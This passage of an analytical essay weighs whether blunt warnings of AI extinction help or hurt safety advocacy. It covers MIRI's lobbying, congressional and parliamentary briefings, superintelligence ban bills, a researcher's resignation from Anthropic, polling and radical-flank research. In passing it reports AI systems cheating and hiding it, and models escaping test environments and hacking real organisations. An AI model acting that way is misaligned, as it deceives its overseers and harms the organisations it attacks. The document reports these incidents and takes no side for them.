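Officials who have dinner with Soares are probably more interested in AI than most, and he can't share all the details of those dinners. Shlegeris also disputes why Washington has become more open, attributing the change almost entirely to improvements in AI. Soares agrees that these helped. He noticed a marked change after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a powerful model, but says officials were already surprisingly receptive before then. He also gives some credit to people who have been bluntly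 briefing Congress, and thinks examples of AI cheating and hiding it have helped at least as much as new capabilities.

His search for endorsements gives a more detailed picture, because he also reports some of the refusals:

| Whom Soares and Yudkowsky approached | Response |
|---|---|
| Seven national security professionals | Five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time |
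| Famous people they didn't know, such as Barack Obama and Oprah Winfrey | Few replied |
| People they knew of through a remote connection, such as Ben Bernanke and Stephen Fry | Almost all took the subject seriously, and most endorsed the book |
| People who work in AI | Most declined to comment |
| Elected officials | Most declined to comment, though some gave private praise |

Soares gives exact figures only for the national security professionals. Even if they were a random sample, the share of all such professionals who would strongly praise the book could be anywhere from about 30% to 96%. He tried to keep a table of the people he reached through remote connections, but it "devolved into chaos". He can't recall any of these attempts failing, though he assumes a few did.

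The seven professionals' response weakens the idea that serious people in security will laugh at a blunt warning. But someone can praise the book without supporting a worldwide halt. The people who could vote on a halt, including the members of Congress who had praised the book privately, were among the most reluctant to be quoted.

### Fifty meetings with congressional staff

*Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, by Akash and hath, describes how Akash Wasil, who was working with the Center for AI Safety, emailed staff across Congress in May and June 2023 and held between 50 and 70 meetings. He had expected people to laugh at the idea of extinction, but many were eager for someone to explain AI to them, and some already worried about something like Skynet, the rogue AI in the *Terminator* films.

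Few of the staffers Wasil met planned to do anything about the risk of extinction. He found that staffers could be sincerely worried about it and still be glad to leave the work to somebody else. About one office in ten was considering introducing AI legislation or playing a central part in someone else's. Roughly four staffers, three Democrats and one Republican, cared a great deal about extinction and were well placed to help with a bill. They accounted for between 6% and 8% of his meetings, and he thinks most of the trip's value came from finding them.

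But Wasil wasn't especially blunt. He included loss of control and superintelligence in a longer list of dangers and rarely made them his main point, though he later wished he had emphasised them more. We can conclude that staff didn't mind hearing about extinction, but we can't tell how they would have reacted to someone who said it was the most likely outcome.

Wasil also knew that staffers are supposed to be kind to visitors and were unlikely to tell him he had wasted their time. In the comments on *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, someone who had tried to do AI policy work in Washington added that offices hire many staffers for their skill at pretending to listen. Wasil therefore gave more weight to what staffers did after the meetings. Some sent him drafts of their work or introduced him to colleagues, and a few introduced him to a total of two members of Congress.

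Other advocates worried him more than the staff did. Before he went, he had consulted 10 to 20 people in AI governance. Several encouraged him, but most were unsure, and one prominent person told him not to go. He felt the AI safety community in Washington put surprisingly strong pressure on people not to be direct, but he thought some of its members would lose influence if they said everything they believed.

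### ControlAI in Westminster

ControlAI began briefing British parliamentarians in late 2024. Its staff tell them about the risk of extinction from AI and ask them to sign a short statement. The statement begins by saying that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and the heads of leading AI companies consider this risk a global priority. In *What we learned from briefing 140 lawmakers on the threat*, a ControlAI adviser recalls that the MPs and staffers who first saw the statement all said nobody would sign anything with the word "extinction" in it. The adviser sometimes believed them. By February 2026, over 100 parliamentarians had signed.

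Those early readers knew Parliament well and could judge the wording for themselves, so their mistake is a reason to be wary of tempering a warning on insiders' advice. It also fits the finding that political professionals are poor at predicting which messages persuade the public.

*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, by lgonza, is the most detailed assessment. lgonza discloses a conflict of interest as a member of Torchbearer Community, which some ControlAI staff helped to found. ControlAI also commented on the draft. By 5 May 2026, ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings and collected 125 signatures, 32 from the devolved legislatures and 93 from Westminster. The Westminster signatories made up about 6% or 7% of all MPs and peers.

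About 48.5% of the politicians who didn't already support the campaign signed after a briefing. This rate is impressive, but politicians who agree to a meeting about superintelligence are probably easier to persuade than those who ignore the invitation. The briefings may not explain all the signatures. If each of 160 meetings was with one new politician, that rate would produce about 78 signatures. Some of the rest signed by email or before their meeting started, so the briefing can't have changed their minds.

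Signing was also easier than the word "extinction" suggests, because the statement reports what experts have said about extinction and signatories didn't have to give a probability or even agree. The only danger it asserts directly is that superintelligent AI would "compromise national and global security". Signatories then call on the government to keep its promise of binding regulation on the most powerful systems. One reader of the adviser's post found the statement wordy and wondered whether ControlAI had wanted to sound measured.

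ControlAI therefore began with a blunt warning and a modest policy request. According to the adviser, staff started arguing for a ban once parliamentarians understood the problem better. This is good evidence that lawmakers will listen to plain talk about extinction. It also supports the cautious advocates' view that one should work up to the larger request.

Another reason the adviser learned to discuss remedies early was that one parliamentarian interrupted a briefing to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" The research on frightening messages would predict this reaction. The adviser had expected Labour and Conservative politicians to need different approaches, but found that a background in computing or a child who worked in technology mattered more than party. The adviser warned against changing the message for each audience, because politicians will notice and stop trusting the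 speaker.

### From signatures to a ban

The signatures led to some parliamentary activity. The House of Lords held two debates on superintelligence in January 2026. In March, Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who had signed the statement, worked with ControlAI on an amendment to a cybersecurity bill. The amendment would let a minister order data centres or AI systems to shut down in an emergency. Eleven MPs sponsored it, while about 46 had signed the statement by May. The Commons had not yet considered the amendment by then.

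ControlAI gained supporters unusually fast, signing up about 94 parliamentarians a year, compared with 87 for the People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on EU membership, and 45 for Zero Hour, which wants a new climate and nature law. But the People's Pledge helped bring about a referendum, and Friends of the Earth's Big Ask campaign, which won the signatures of 412 MPs, led to the Climate Change Act of 2008. Some 200,000 people wrote to their MPs as part of the Big Ask, while ControlAI's British subscribers had sent just over 10,000 emails. lgonza acknowledges that many campaigns stall between winning support in Parliament and changing the law.

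ControlAI has also started work in other countries. Andrea (2026) writes in *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report* that by March the group had briefed 279 lawmakers in all, as well as more than 90 congressional offices in the United States. Its work led to a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament, where Bourgon and Leahy were among the witnesses. Unlike private meetings, these hearings put blunt warnings on the official record.

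In September 2026 British lawmakers faced a much harder request when Sobel introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to ban superintelligence. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* explains that the bill would create new criminal offences, restrict work that leads towards superintelligence and oblige the government to seek a worldwide ban. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports that more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, in support. The government replied that it did not support the bill.

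A substantial group of lawmakers has now publicly asked for nearly what MIRI wants. That would have been hard to imagine in 2023, when reporters laughed at Yudkowsky's article. But many of the best-known signatories no longer hold office and have less to lose than a serving minister. Bills of this kind very rarely become law without government support.

Sobel also chose his words with some care, speaking of sovereignty and national security. In the speech that Pinsent Masons quotes, he called superintelligence "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres" and told MPs that "we need to take back control", the slogan of the campaign to leave the EU. The quoted passages don't mention extinction. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat* (Ahmed, 2026) describes a similar emphasis in the House of Lords, where Luciana Berger has led the push with ControlAI.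 Soares might find Sobel's wording too mild, but Sobel didn't play down the danger, and he still asked for a complete ban.

Two weeks later, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a comparable bill in the United States. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that it would ban superintelligence permanently and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry. Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* adds that offenders could go to prison for up to 20 years. Pinsent Masons thought the bill was unlikely to advance because the Trump administration and the Republican majority in Congress favour rapid AI development. Here too, persuading some lawmakers of the danger may not be enough to pass a law. The bill also came during a month of public alarm about AI, when several senators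 were reacting to a warning from inside Anthropic, so it can be credited only partly to advocates' earlier briefings.

### What moved the British government

Burnham's government was slower to choose a position. In October it was still struggling to agree on how far AI rules should go and which risks they should address (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). On 30 November Burnham told a committee of senior MPs that the world was approaching "a dangerous tipping point", at which AI might improve itself in ways that people could not control.

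The Prime Minister announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and promised to seek an international agreement during Britain's presidency of the G20. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four principles for the agreement, including human control of AI, openness about risks and independent checks on developers. The announcement doesn't mention extinction or a ban. The government also planned to amend the cybersecurity bill that Sobel had tried to change, but only to promise a review of whether the new rules should cover government services.

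Burnham gave his reasons in the session, which *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) transcribes. He cited the government's AI Security Institute, the leaders of AI companies and other heads of government. The institute had written to him the day before that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though it was "highly uncertain" about this. Burnham added that he didn't want to alarm anybody or suggest that "all is doom".

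This gives cautious advocates some encouragement, since a carefully hedged letter from a trusted source seems to have moved the prime minister more than a blunt campaign did. But the institute may have written exactly what it believed, without tempering it. It was also warning of a loss of control, which Amodei had in 2023 called too distant to approach directly. And ControlAI may have helped indirectly, since the 70 lawmakers had asked Burnham to use the G20 presidency for an international agreement on superintelligence.

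Recent events also made the warning easier to believe. Burnham said that Britain's cybersecurity centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. He suspected that AI tools had made possible a recent attack, still under investigation, on the department that pays pensions and benefits.

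## What did the September 2026 warning from inside Anthropic change?

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and explained why in a long post on X. He was 27 and had spent about three years researching how to train AI models, the last four months at Anthropic and the rest at OpenAI. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, quotes him as saying that "neither company is acting responsibly". He wrote that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake for civilization, while Anthropic's understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first". He said the people who build AI "earnestly believe" it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He added that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private.

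Three colleagues who still worked at Anthropic backed Coxon. Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%, and said that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads one of Anthropic's safety teams, wrote in a personal capacity that companies keep building AI because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals. According to Axios, he also said that more senior employees tend to be more concerned. Joe Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

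People outside the company then expressed similar concern. Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* on 9 September that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable". Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano saw "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term".

Coxon was blunt about the outcome and the date, but he was describing what other people believed, and it was Hubinger who gave a probability. Coxon also gave critics of tempering their first statement from an insider that executives say less in public than they believe. But some executives had already stopped sounding mild. Days before he resigned, Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders had said that AI was entering a frightening phase that might be hard to control.

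### How far the post travelled

Lichtenberg compares Coxon's post with two earlier resignations over safety. Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril". The later counts for Coxon come from Axios' *Scoop* and Forlini (2026) in Fortune.

| Post | Views | Date of the count |
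|---|---|---|
| Leike, May 2024 | 6.1 million | Published September 2026 |
| Sharma, February 2026 | About 1 million | Within 48 hours of posting |
| Coxon, 8 September 2026 | Over 115 million | 9 September |
| Coxon, 8 September 2026 | Over 150 million | Afternoon of 10 September |

Two days after it was posted, Coxon's post therefore had about 150 times as many views as Sharma's. A view means only that the post appeared on a screen, and one person can account for several, but differences in counting can't explain a gap that large.

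### What politicians did

Within about 48 hours, Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell". Cruz chairs the Senate committee that oversees the Commerce Department, which has its own AI safety researchers. A year earlier, in *Will AI's Future be American?*, he had stressed beating China and promoted a bill to give AI developers more room to test and deploy their products. His language about the danger had clearly changed, but his policy may not have, since he could be afraid of AI and still want America to build it first.

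The journalist Courtney Rozen reported that Democrats led the calls for new rules and a smaller number of Republicans joined them. Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, wanted to "pump the brakes" until there were mandatory safeguards and a testing regime. Some Republicans had opposed their party's leaders on AI well before Coxon resigned. Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* describes how Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson rebelled against a proposed moratorium on state AI laws.

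In Britain a former Treasury minister called for a multinational treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed a ban on developing "out-of-control" models. Coxon had little influence on the text of that month's two bills to ban superintelligence, since ControlAI had drafted Alex Sobel's and Bernie Sanders was already working on legislation to pause AI development. The warning probably brought both bills more attention than they would have had in August, though neither is likely to become law.

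AI companies also asked for restraint. OpenAI said it was pushing for mandatory national safety requirements, and by 14 September Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk had all urged a slowdown. But some of this was under way before Coxon resigned. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had favoured a slowdown in a blog post the previous Sunday.

Donald Trump met AI executives at the White House on 29 September. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that he resisted a slowdown because he feared China would gain an advantage. Andy Burnham went further in November, when he promised to seek an international agreement. Coxon may have influenced him indirectly, by making it easier for the AI company leaders Burnham cited to speak up.

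### Did the public change its mind?

Many Americans feared extinction from AI before they had heard of Coxon. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites an October 2025 Yahoo News and YouGov survey of 1,770 adults, 53% of whom thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity. Yet Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters, taken between 29 May and 3 June 2026, in which only 27% thought AI extinction likely.

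On 16 September Common Dreams reported that 63% of Americans feared AI could end humanity. That was more than double the share in the June poll and ten points above the share in the October poll. Half of the frightened public surely hadn't calmed down in the eight months between those two polls, which worded the question differently and sampled different groups. It is therefore easy to find whatever effect one wants by choosing which poll to compare with the September figure.

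Repeating a question in the same words gives a fairer test, and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) did so on 30 September. It found that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, "little changed" from 30 March. However, people can grow more afraid of extinction without changing their view of AI in daily life. In the same poll, 73% were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, but there is no earlier figure for comparison.

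YouGov has asked about extinction for longer. Its *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. The rise among liberals took place over three years, and the figures moved a good deal in between. YouGov found 46% of all Americans concerned in April 2023, and by late 2024 the share was 36%, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*.

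The best sign that public concern rose quickly comes from two YouGov surveys taken soon after the resignation. *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) covers 18 to 21 September, and *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* followed the week of warnings. Both would also reflect any alarm about the summer's hacking incidents. In the American survey, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks very serious. The warning seems to have worried Republican voters less than Democrats, even though Cruz, a Republican, took it up so readily.

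The AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research surveyed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, Labow (2026) reports that 64% held this view, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. The result is a useful baseline for later polls, but AP-NORC published no earlier result to compare it with. Even with an earlier poll, two surveys that each had this one's 2.9-point margin of error couldn't reliably detect a change of less than about four points (2.9 × √2).

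So the public may have become somewhat more worried, though nobody can say by how much. Their views on what to do are clearer. Quinnipiac found that 30% favoured stopping work on powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated, and another 47% favoured slowing down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* similarly concluded that Americans want to slow AI development rather than stop it. MIRI could count the 30% as some support, since a halt until safety can be shown is close to what it asks for.

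Few people seem to have changed their behavior. SmarterArticles suggests that many readers mentioned the warning to whoever was in the room and were using a chatbot again within the hour. In the June poll, only 6% of voters had named AI among their two most important issues, and Wiblin's November account suggests that AI still ranked fairly low.

### Why this warning and not the earlier ones?

Lichtenberg's main explanation is that Coxon had better timing. Several pollsters found that Americans turned against data centres in February and March 2026. By September, 77% of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos survey were worried about electricity prices, and at least 71% in two other polls opposed a data centre in their area. The governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, who had welcomed the industry, moved over the summer to pause or restrict new projects. People who already resented AI companies were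 presumably more willing to believe the worst about them.

Resentment of data centres can explain why the audience was receptive, but it explains the views of individual posts less well. Sharma's resignation post appeared just as opinion was turning against data centres, yet it got about a sixth of the views Leike's had received in 2024, when hardly anybody objected to the centres. A high electricity bill also doesn't give people a reason to think AI will kill them.

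The summer's incidents are a better candidate, because they gave people a reason. AI models at more than one company had broken out of test environments and hacked real organisations, which Marks cited in his thread. In July, after two OpenAI models escaped, employees across the leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Lichtenberg reports more than 1,100 signers and Nolan more than 1,300, including OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic.

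Over a thousand insiders, some of them very senior, made a measured request in the July letter, but it got a smaller political response than the September post in which Coxon, a junior researcher, wrote that AI could kill us all. Advocates of blunt candor would predict this, but the letter also had no central figure, and nobody gave up a job to sign it. In the two months between the letter and the post, more incidents came to light and OpenAI's leaders became more outspoken. Bluntness had also failed to produce such a response a year earlier, when Yudkowsky and Soares put "everyone dies" on the cover of a book. Coxon's post spread much further than anything they had written.

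Colleagues who still worked at Anthropic also confirmed what Coxon said, which Lichtenberg lists first among the differences from earlier episodes. Hubinger's reply seems to have mattered a great deal. SmarterArticles opens with Hubinger's one-in-ten figure before mentioning Coxon's resignation, and *Newsnight* asked Hinton about the figure. Without Hubinger's reply, journalists would have had only a departing employee's description of what unnamed people believe.

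Coxon's financial sacrifice can't explain the early surge. He left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, and giving up money like this makes a warning more believable. But Axios first reported it after interviewing him on 9 September, when the post already had more than 115 million views. The news may have helped him keep the public's trust afterwards. He still owned shares in OpenAI, though he had criticised both companies.

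Luck may account for much of the rest. Lichtenberg describes what the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which people find a claim more plausible each time they hear it, so they repeat it more. True and false claims can set one off equally easily. The trigger can be as trivial as which accounts shared a post in its first hour. The Daily Wire, a conservative outlet, complained that "this random guy" had appeared on almost every television station in a single night.

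More than one of these explanations could be true, and we can't separate them using a single event. The cascade matters most for an insider considering a public resignation. The three resignation posts averaged about 52 million views, but the median was 6.1 million, and anyone resigning for the publicity should expect something closer to the median.

### Does talk of doom sell AI?

Critics have long suspected AI companies of advertising their products by calling them dangerous. In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, the communication scholar Michael Serazio (2026) accepts that the risk may be real, but thinks warnings like Coxon's help to sell AI whether or not the speaker intends it. He reasons that investors have put enormous sums into AI and need to believe it is extraordinarily powerful, and if it can wipe out civilization, "it can surely handle some work emails".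 The timing gave his argument some support, since Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion.

Coxon answered that he no longer had anything to gain from Anthropic's valuation. Hubinger and Marks could not give that answer because they had stayed at the company. In their defense, Axios wrote that dozens of people inside the companies had sounded increasingly frightened in private conversations over several months, but it also called the warnings vague and impossible to verify.

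Coxon's own account fits the sales theory badly. If warnings of doom sold AI, executives would have little reason to tone down their fears for the press. It was also unclear whether the warnings helped sales. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, notes that AI shares fell during the week of warnings, and three weeks later 74% of Americans told Quinnipiac that they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. However, a few days of share prices prove little, and a company might alarm the public while impressing the businesses that buy its software.

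Lennard objects that talk of extinction lets executives avoid addressing the harms AI already does. She finds it suspicious that they raised the alarm just as Americans were uniting against data centres and New York was banning AI from classrooms. If they hoped to change the subject, they failed. Data centres still featured in major midterm races in October, and AP-NORC found that about eight in ten adults wanted the government to prioritise protecting workers, roughly as many as wanted it to keep AI under human control. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments also suggest that people can worry about extinction and present harms at the same time.

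The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, objects that journalists treated Coxon and Hubinger as authorities because they work on the technology, and hardly asked what their claims were based on. This seems fair, since neither man's posts give an argument for his conclusion. Ball also says that the industry itself imposed the story that AI could destroy humanity. His own examples suggest otherwise, since he traces the idea through the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the physicist Stephen Hawking, and Yudkowsky and Soares, none of whom was selling AI.

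Forlini, a reporter who covers AI every day, made the more practical complaint that Coxon left readers anxious without telling them what to do. Coxon had urged researchers at the companies to "call for different conditions", and he wanted governments to regulate AI and slow it down, but that gave ordinary readers no obvious next step. Frightening messages work better when they include one.

### How "could" became a deadline

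Coxon wrote that AI *could* kill everyone by the end of the decade. In *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, the physicist Edwar Davila Montenegro (2026) accepts that wording but worries about what happens when people repeat it as a date. AInauten left out the "could" in its headline, *Lawmakers blast AI companies after researcher warns of human extinction by 2030*.

He argues that a forecast of extinction by 2030 is right only if someone builds a dangerous system by then and uses it, and the system defeats every safeguard and kills everybody. Evidence that AI could carry out a major cyberattack supports only the first steps in that sequence. He would like editors to say near the top of a story whether an alarming claim rests on an experiment or on someone's judgement. He also thinks credible mechanisms of severe harm can justify precautions before anyone has a precise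 probability.

Readers could also easily attach Hubinger's number to Coxon's date, the end of the decade. Hubinger gave more than 10% for the next ten years, and the end of the decade was about four years away. If the risk were exactly 10% over ten years and the same each year, it would be about 4% over four years (1 − 0.9<sup>0.4</sup>). Hubinger may think the risk is higher than his minimum, or that most of it comes early, but he did not say there was a 10% chance of extinction by 2030.

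Advocates have a selfish reason to correct this. If Hubinger's figure is near its minimum, humanity will most likely still be here in January 2031. That would not contradict what Coxon actually said, but people who remember a prediction of "extinction by 2030" will conclude that the researchers raised a false alarm, and may not listen to the next warning.

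## Does a blunt wing help or hurt a moderate one?

If people decide that a blunt advocate raised a false alarm, they may stop listening to her cautious colleagues too. But she may also help those colleagues, because a senator who has just heard MIRI ask for a worldwide halt may find a request for safety reports modest.

A movement's radicals can increase support for its moderates by making them look reasonable, or reduce it by discrediting the whole movement. Sociologists call this the radical flank effect. In *Radical Flank Effects*, Haines defines how radical a group is by how legitimate outsiders consider its aims, language and tactics. By that definition, MIRI can be a radical flank because of its aims or language, even if it doesn't use disruptive tactics such as blocking roads.

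The historical evidence doesn't show which effect is more common. Some researchers have found that moderates gained from having radicals around, and others have found no effect. Even when the moderates gained, the radicals may not have been the cause, because activists sometimes turn to drastic tactics when moderates are already winning most of the public's attention.

### Experiments with invented groups

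Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, avoided this problem by inventing the groups. They ran two online experiments with a total of 2,772 people, one on animal rights and one on climate change. Each person read about two organisations and said how much they supported each. The researchers varied the first organisation's goals and tactics separately, and kept the second as the same peaceful, moderate group throughout.

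In the climate experiment, the first group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels for cars and heating over 15 years or to end all use of fossil fuels within a year. Its members either held marches and teach-ins or damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones at employees' cars. Average support for the second, moderate group, out of 100, was:

| First group's goal | First group was peaceful | First group was destructive |
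|---|---|---|
| Phase-out over 15 years | 68.4 | 73.5 |
| End all use within a year | 70.2 | 72.8 |

Reading about a group that used destructive tactics raised people's support for the moderates by about four points. In both experiments the gain was about 0.14 standard deviations, roughly half the average effect of a frightening message. People also saw the moderates as less radical and identified with them more. Republicans and Democrats reacted similarly, and support for the wider cause didn't fall.

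MIRI resembles the peaceful group with the radical goal. The researchers concluded that goals had no consistent effect on support for the moderates. In both experiments, the moderates did slightly better alongside a peaceful group with a radical goal than alongside one with a moderate goal, but the differences could easily be due to chance. In the climate experiment, the difference was under two points, with a margin of error of nearly four.

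In the animal rights experiment, a radical goal also cut support for the group that held it from 4.46 to 2.53 on a seven-point scale, about twice the drop that radical tactics caused. MIRI may therefore lose support because of its demand without increasing support for anyone else's.

However, Simpson and colleagues varied the group's goals and actions, not how bad it thought the danger was. No participant read about a group that expected climate change to kill everyone. An official may find one expert's 10% estimate of extinction risk easier to accept after hearing another expert say 90%, but these experiments didn't test that.

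### Real protests and later tests

In November 2022 the British group Just Stop Oil spent a week disrupting the M25, the motorway around London. Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,415 people before and after. Support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate group, rose from about 50% to about 53% within two weeks, and the researchers linked the rise to greater awareness of Just Stop Oil. But the study had no comparison group, and a UN climate summit was in the news at the same time, so people who followed the summit might have heard more about both groups.

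In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues had people read made-up newspaper articles about two protests. In the first experiment, on a British university's cuts to sustainable catering, a radical flank raised support for the moderates. In the second, on fracking in the United States, it lowered support for the radicals instead. People who already sympathised with the cause reacted more strongly to the tactics, so an AI safety researcher's reaction to PauseAI may be a poor guide to how a typical voter will react.

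Other experiments suggest that radicals can damage the cause itself. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements* reports three, on animal rights, Black Lives Matter and anti-Trump protests. Extreme tactics made people identify less with the movement and support its cause less. The researchers count inflammatory rhetoric as an extreme tactic, so an advocate who calls AI engineers murderers might do this kind of harm, but calmly putting the risk of extinction at 50% is not inflammatory.

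None of these experiments was about AI. One suggestive case comes from Britain in autumn 2026, when Andy Burnham promised to seek an international agreement two months after his government rejected a ban on superintelligence. This is what we would expect to see if a radical flank helped moderates, but the letter from the AI Security Institute alone may explain the promise.

### "Defund the Police"

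Simpson and colleagues left a movement's opponents out of their study, and they warn that moderates could lose support if opponents convince the public that radicals and moderates are one group. American campaigners for police reform had this problem after 2020.

Activists across the country took up the slogan "Defund the Police" after a police officer murdered George Floyd in Minneapolis in May 2020. Some wanted to abolish the police. Others wanted to move part of the police budget to services such as housing and mental health care, and hoped a drastic demand would make cuts easier to win. Within weeks, a majority of the Minneapolis city council pledged to dismantle the city's police department.

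In an ABC News/Ipsos poll that June, 34% of Americans supported the call to defund the police and 64% opposed it. When the pollsters described the policy as moving money from the police to social programmes, support was 39%. The slogan may have lowered support by a few points, but gentler wording wouldn't have won a majority. Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans who wanted less spending on their local police fell from 25% in June 2020 to 15% in September 2021, while the share who wanted more rose from 31% to 47%. Murders had risen sharply, so the slogan doesn't explain the whole shift. In November 2021, Minneapolis voters rejected a plan to replace their police department.

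Joe Biden said in June 2020 that he opposed defunding the police. Donald Trump's campaign linked him to the idea anyway, in an advertisement where a 911 caller reaches a recorded message. Biden won, but some Democrats blamed the slogan "defund the police" for their party's losses in Congress. When talks on a milder police reform bill collapsed in 2021, the lead Republican negotiator, Tim Scott, said he would not take part in defunding the police. Opponents could do the same to a lobbyist who asks only for incident reports from AI companies, by calling her bill the first step towards a ban.

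Abolitionists used the slogan sincerely, but it overstated what many others who repeated it wanted, and they had to explain that they didn't mean taking away all of the police's money. Yudkowsky and Soares mean their book's title literally, so they don't have to qualify it that way. But an opponent can still quote the title against a moderate.

### A portfolio of strategies

In his 2026 reply to Bensinger, Scott Alexander complained that the blunt wing was hurting the movement's moderates. He thinks every plan for surviving superintelligence will probably fail, so advocates should try many at once, with some people campaigning for a pause while others do safety research inside AI companies or advise governments. He thought most of the field was doing this admirably, but that MIRI and a few people at PauseAI were trying to sabotage every strategy except their own. He supported their campaign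 in theory, but feared they would use any help he gave them for "knifing other safety advocates".

Alexander also argued that if MIRI had got its way, nobody would have founded Anthropic and safety-minded people would have stayed out of the other companies, leaving the race to companies that cared less about safety. The race might have started a couple of years later, but he thought the delay would have been worthless because people recognize the danger only as AI advances.

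As an invented example, suppose three independent strategies each have a 10% chance of preventing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. If the advocates of one strategy raise its chance to 15% by attacking the other two, but halve the others' chances to 5% each, the total falls to about 23%. They would have to raise their own strategy's chance to about 19% to keep the total at 27%.

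The example assumes that the other strategies do no harm, which Bensinger denies. He says Anthropic has undermined a treaty by dismissing the possibility of coordination between America and China, and may have left the world with years less time by working on AI that improves itself. On this view, Anthropic has made MIRI's strategy less likely to work, and criticising the company might undo some of the harm.

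Bensinger also asked how his criticism could sabotage anything. He doubted that a key researcher at Anthropic would get depressed and stop work because MIRI refused to call the company the good guys. He also asked why Alexander counted Amodei's own criticism of MIRI as cooperation. He recalled that when MIRI privately expressed doubts about the early OpenAI, people replied that supporting Altman and Musk was crucial because Demis Hassabis couldn't be trusted. A rule against criticising allies would have discouraged MIRI from raising those doubts.

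After Yudkowsky said that staff members' posts were not MIRI policy, Alexander took back his claim that MIRI had a strategy of undermining others. Buck Shlegeris thought MIRI put very little of its effort into attacking other advocates. He found many of the attacks foolish and counterproductive, but thought the critics sincerely believed that the other strategies were bad or that the people behind them were corrupt.

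A sincere critic can still put off donors and recruits, so Bensinger's good faith doesn't show that his criticism is harmless. But Alexander mostly described what would have happened if MIRI had prevailed years ago. His case would be stronger if he had named a project that MIRI's criticism stopped.

### Amodei keeps his distance

In his January 2026 essay "The Adolescence of Technology", Amodei warns against "doomerism". He means both the belief that doom is inevitable, which he calls self-fulfilling, and a "quasi-religious" way of thinking about AI risk. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 some of the least sensible voices became the most prominent, and that their off-putting language and extreme demands made a backlash inevitable.

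Amodei was in effect claiming that the blunt wing had hurt everyone else. That is possible, but AI companies were also lobbying against regulation in those years, and Trump returned to office in 2025 wanting to build AI faster. The contrast may have helped Amodei. Simpson and colleagues think that moderates can gain more from a radical flank if they openly distance themselves from it. A chief executive who sees a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly" can seem sober next to people who say that everyone will die.

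Bensinger thinks the passage misrepresents Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, and that Amodei made this harder to check by not naming them. He also finds it odd that Amodei calls pessimism about alignment self-fulfilling and then dismisses an agreement with China. If leaders assume a treaty is impossible, they won't try to negotiate one.

Ryan Greenblatt, whom Bensinger quotes, had different objections. He thought Amodei implied that Anthropic would have the danger under control if it led the race by a small margin, and he doubted that many of the company's safety staff believed this. He also worried that people who skimmed the essay would miss how bad an outcome Amodei had in mind, including a substantial chance that most humans die.

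### "Not a safe AI company"

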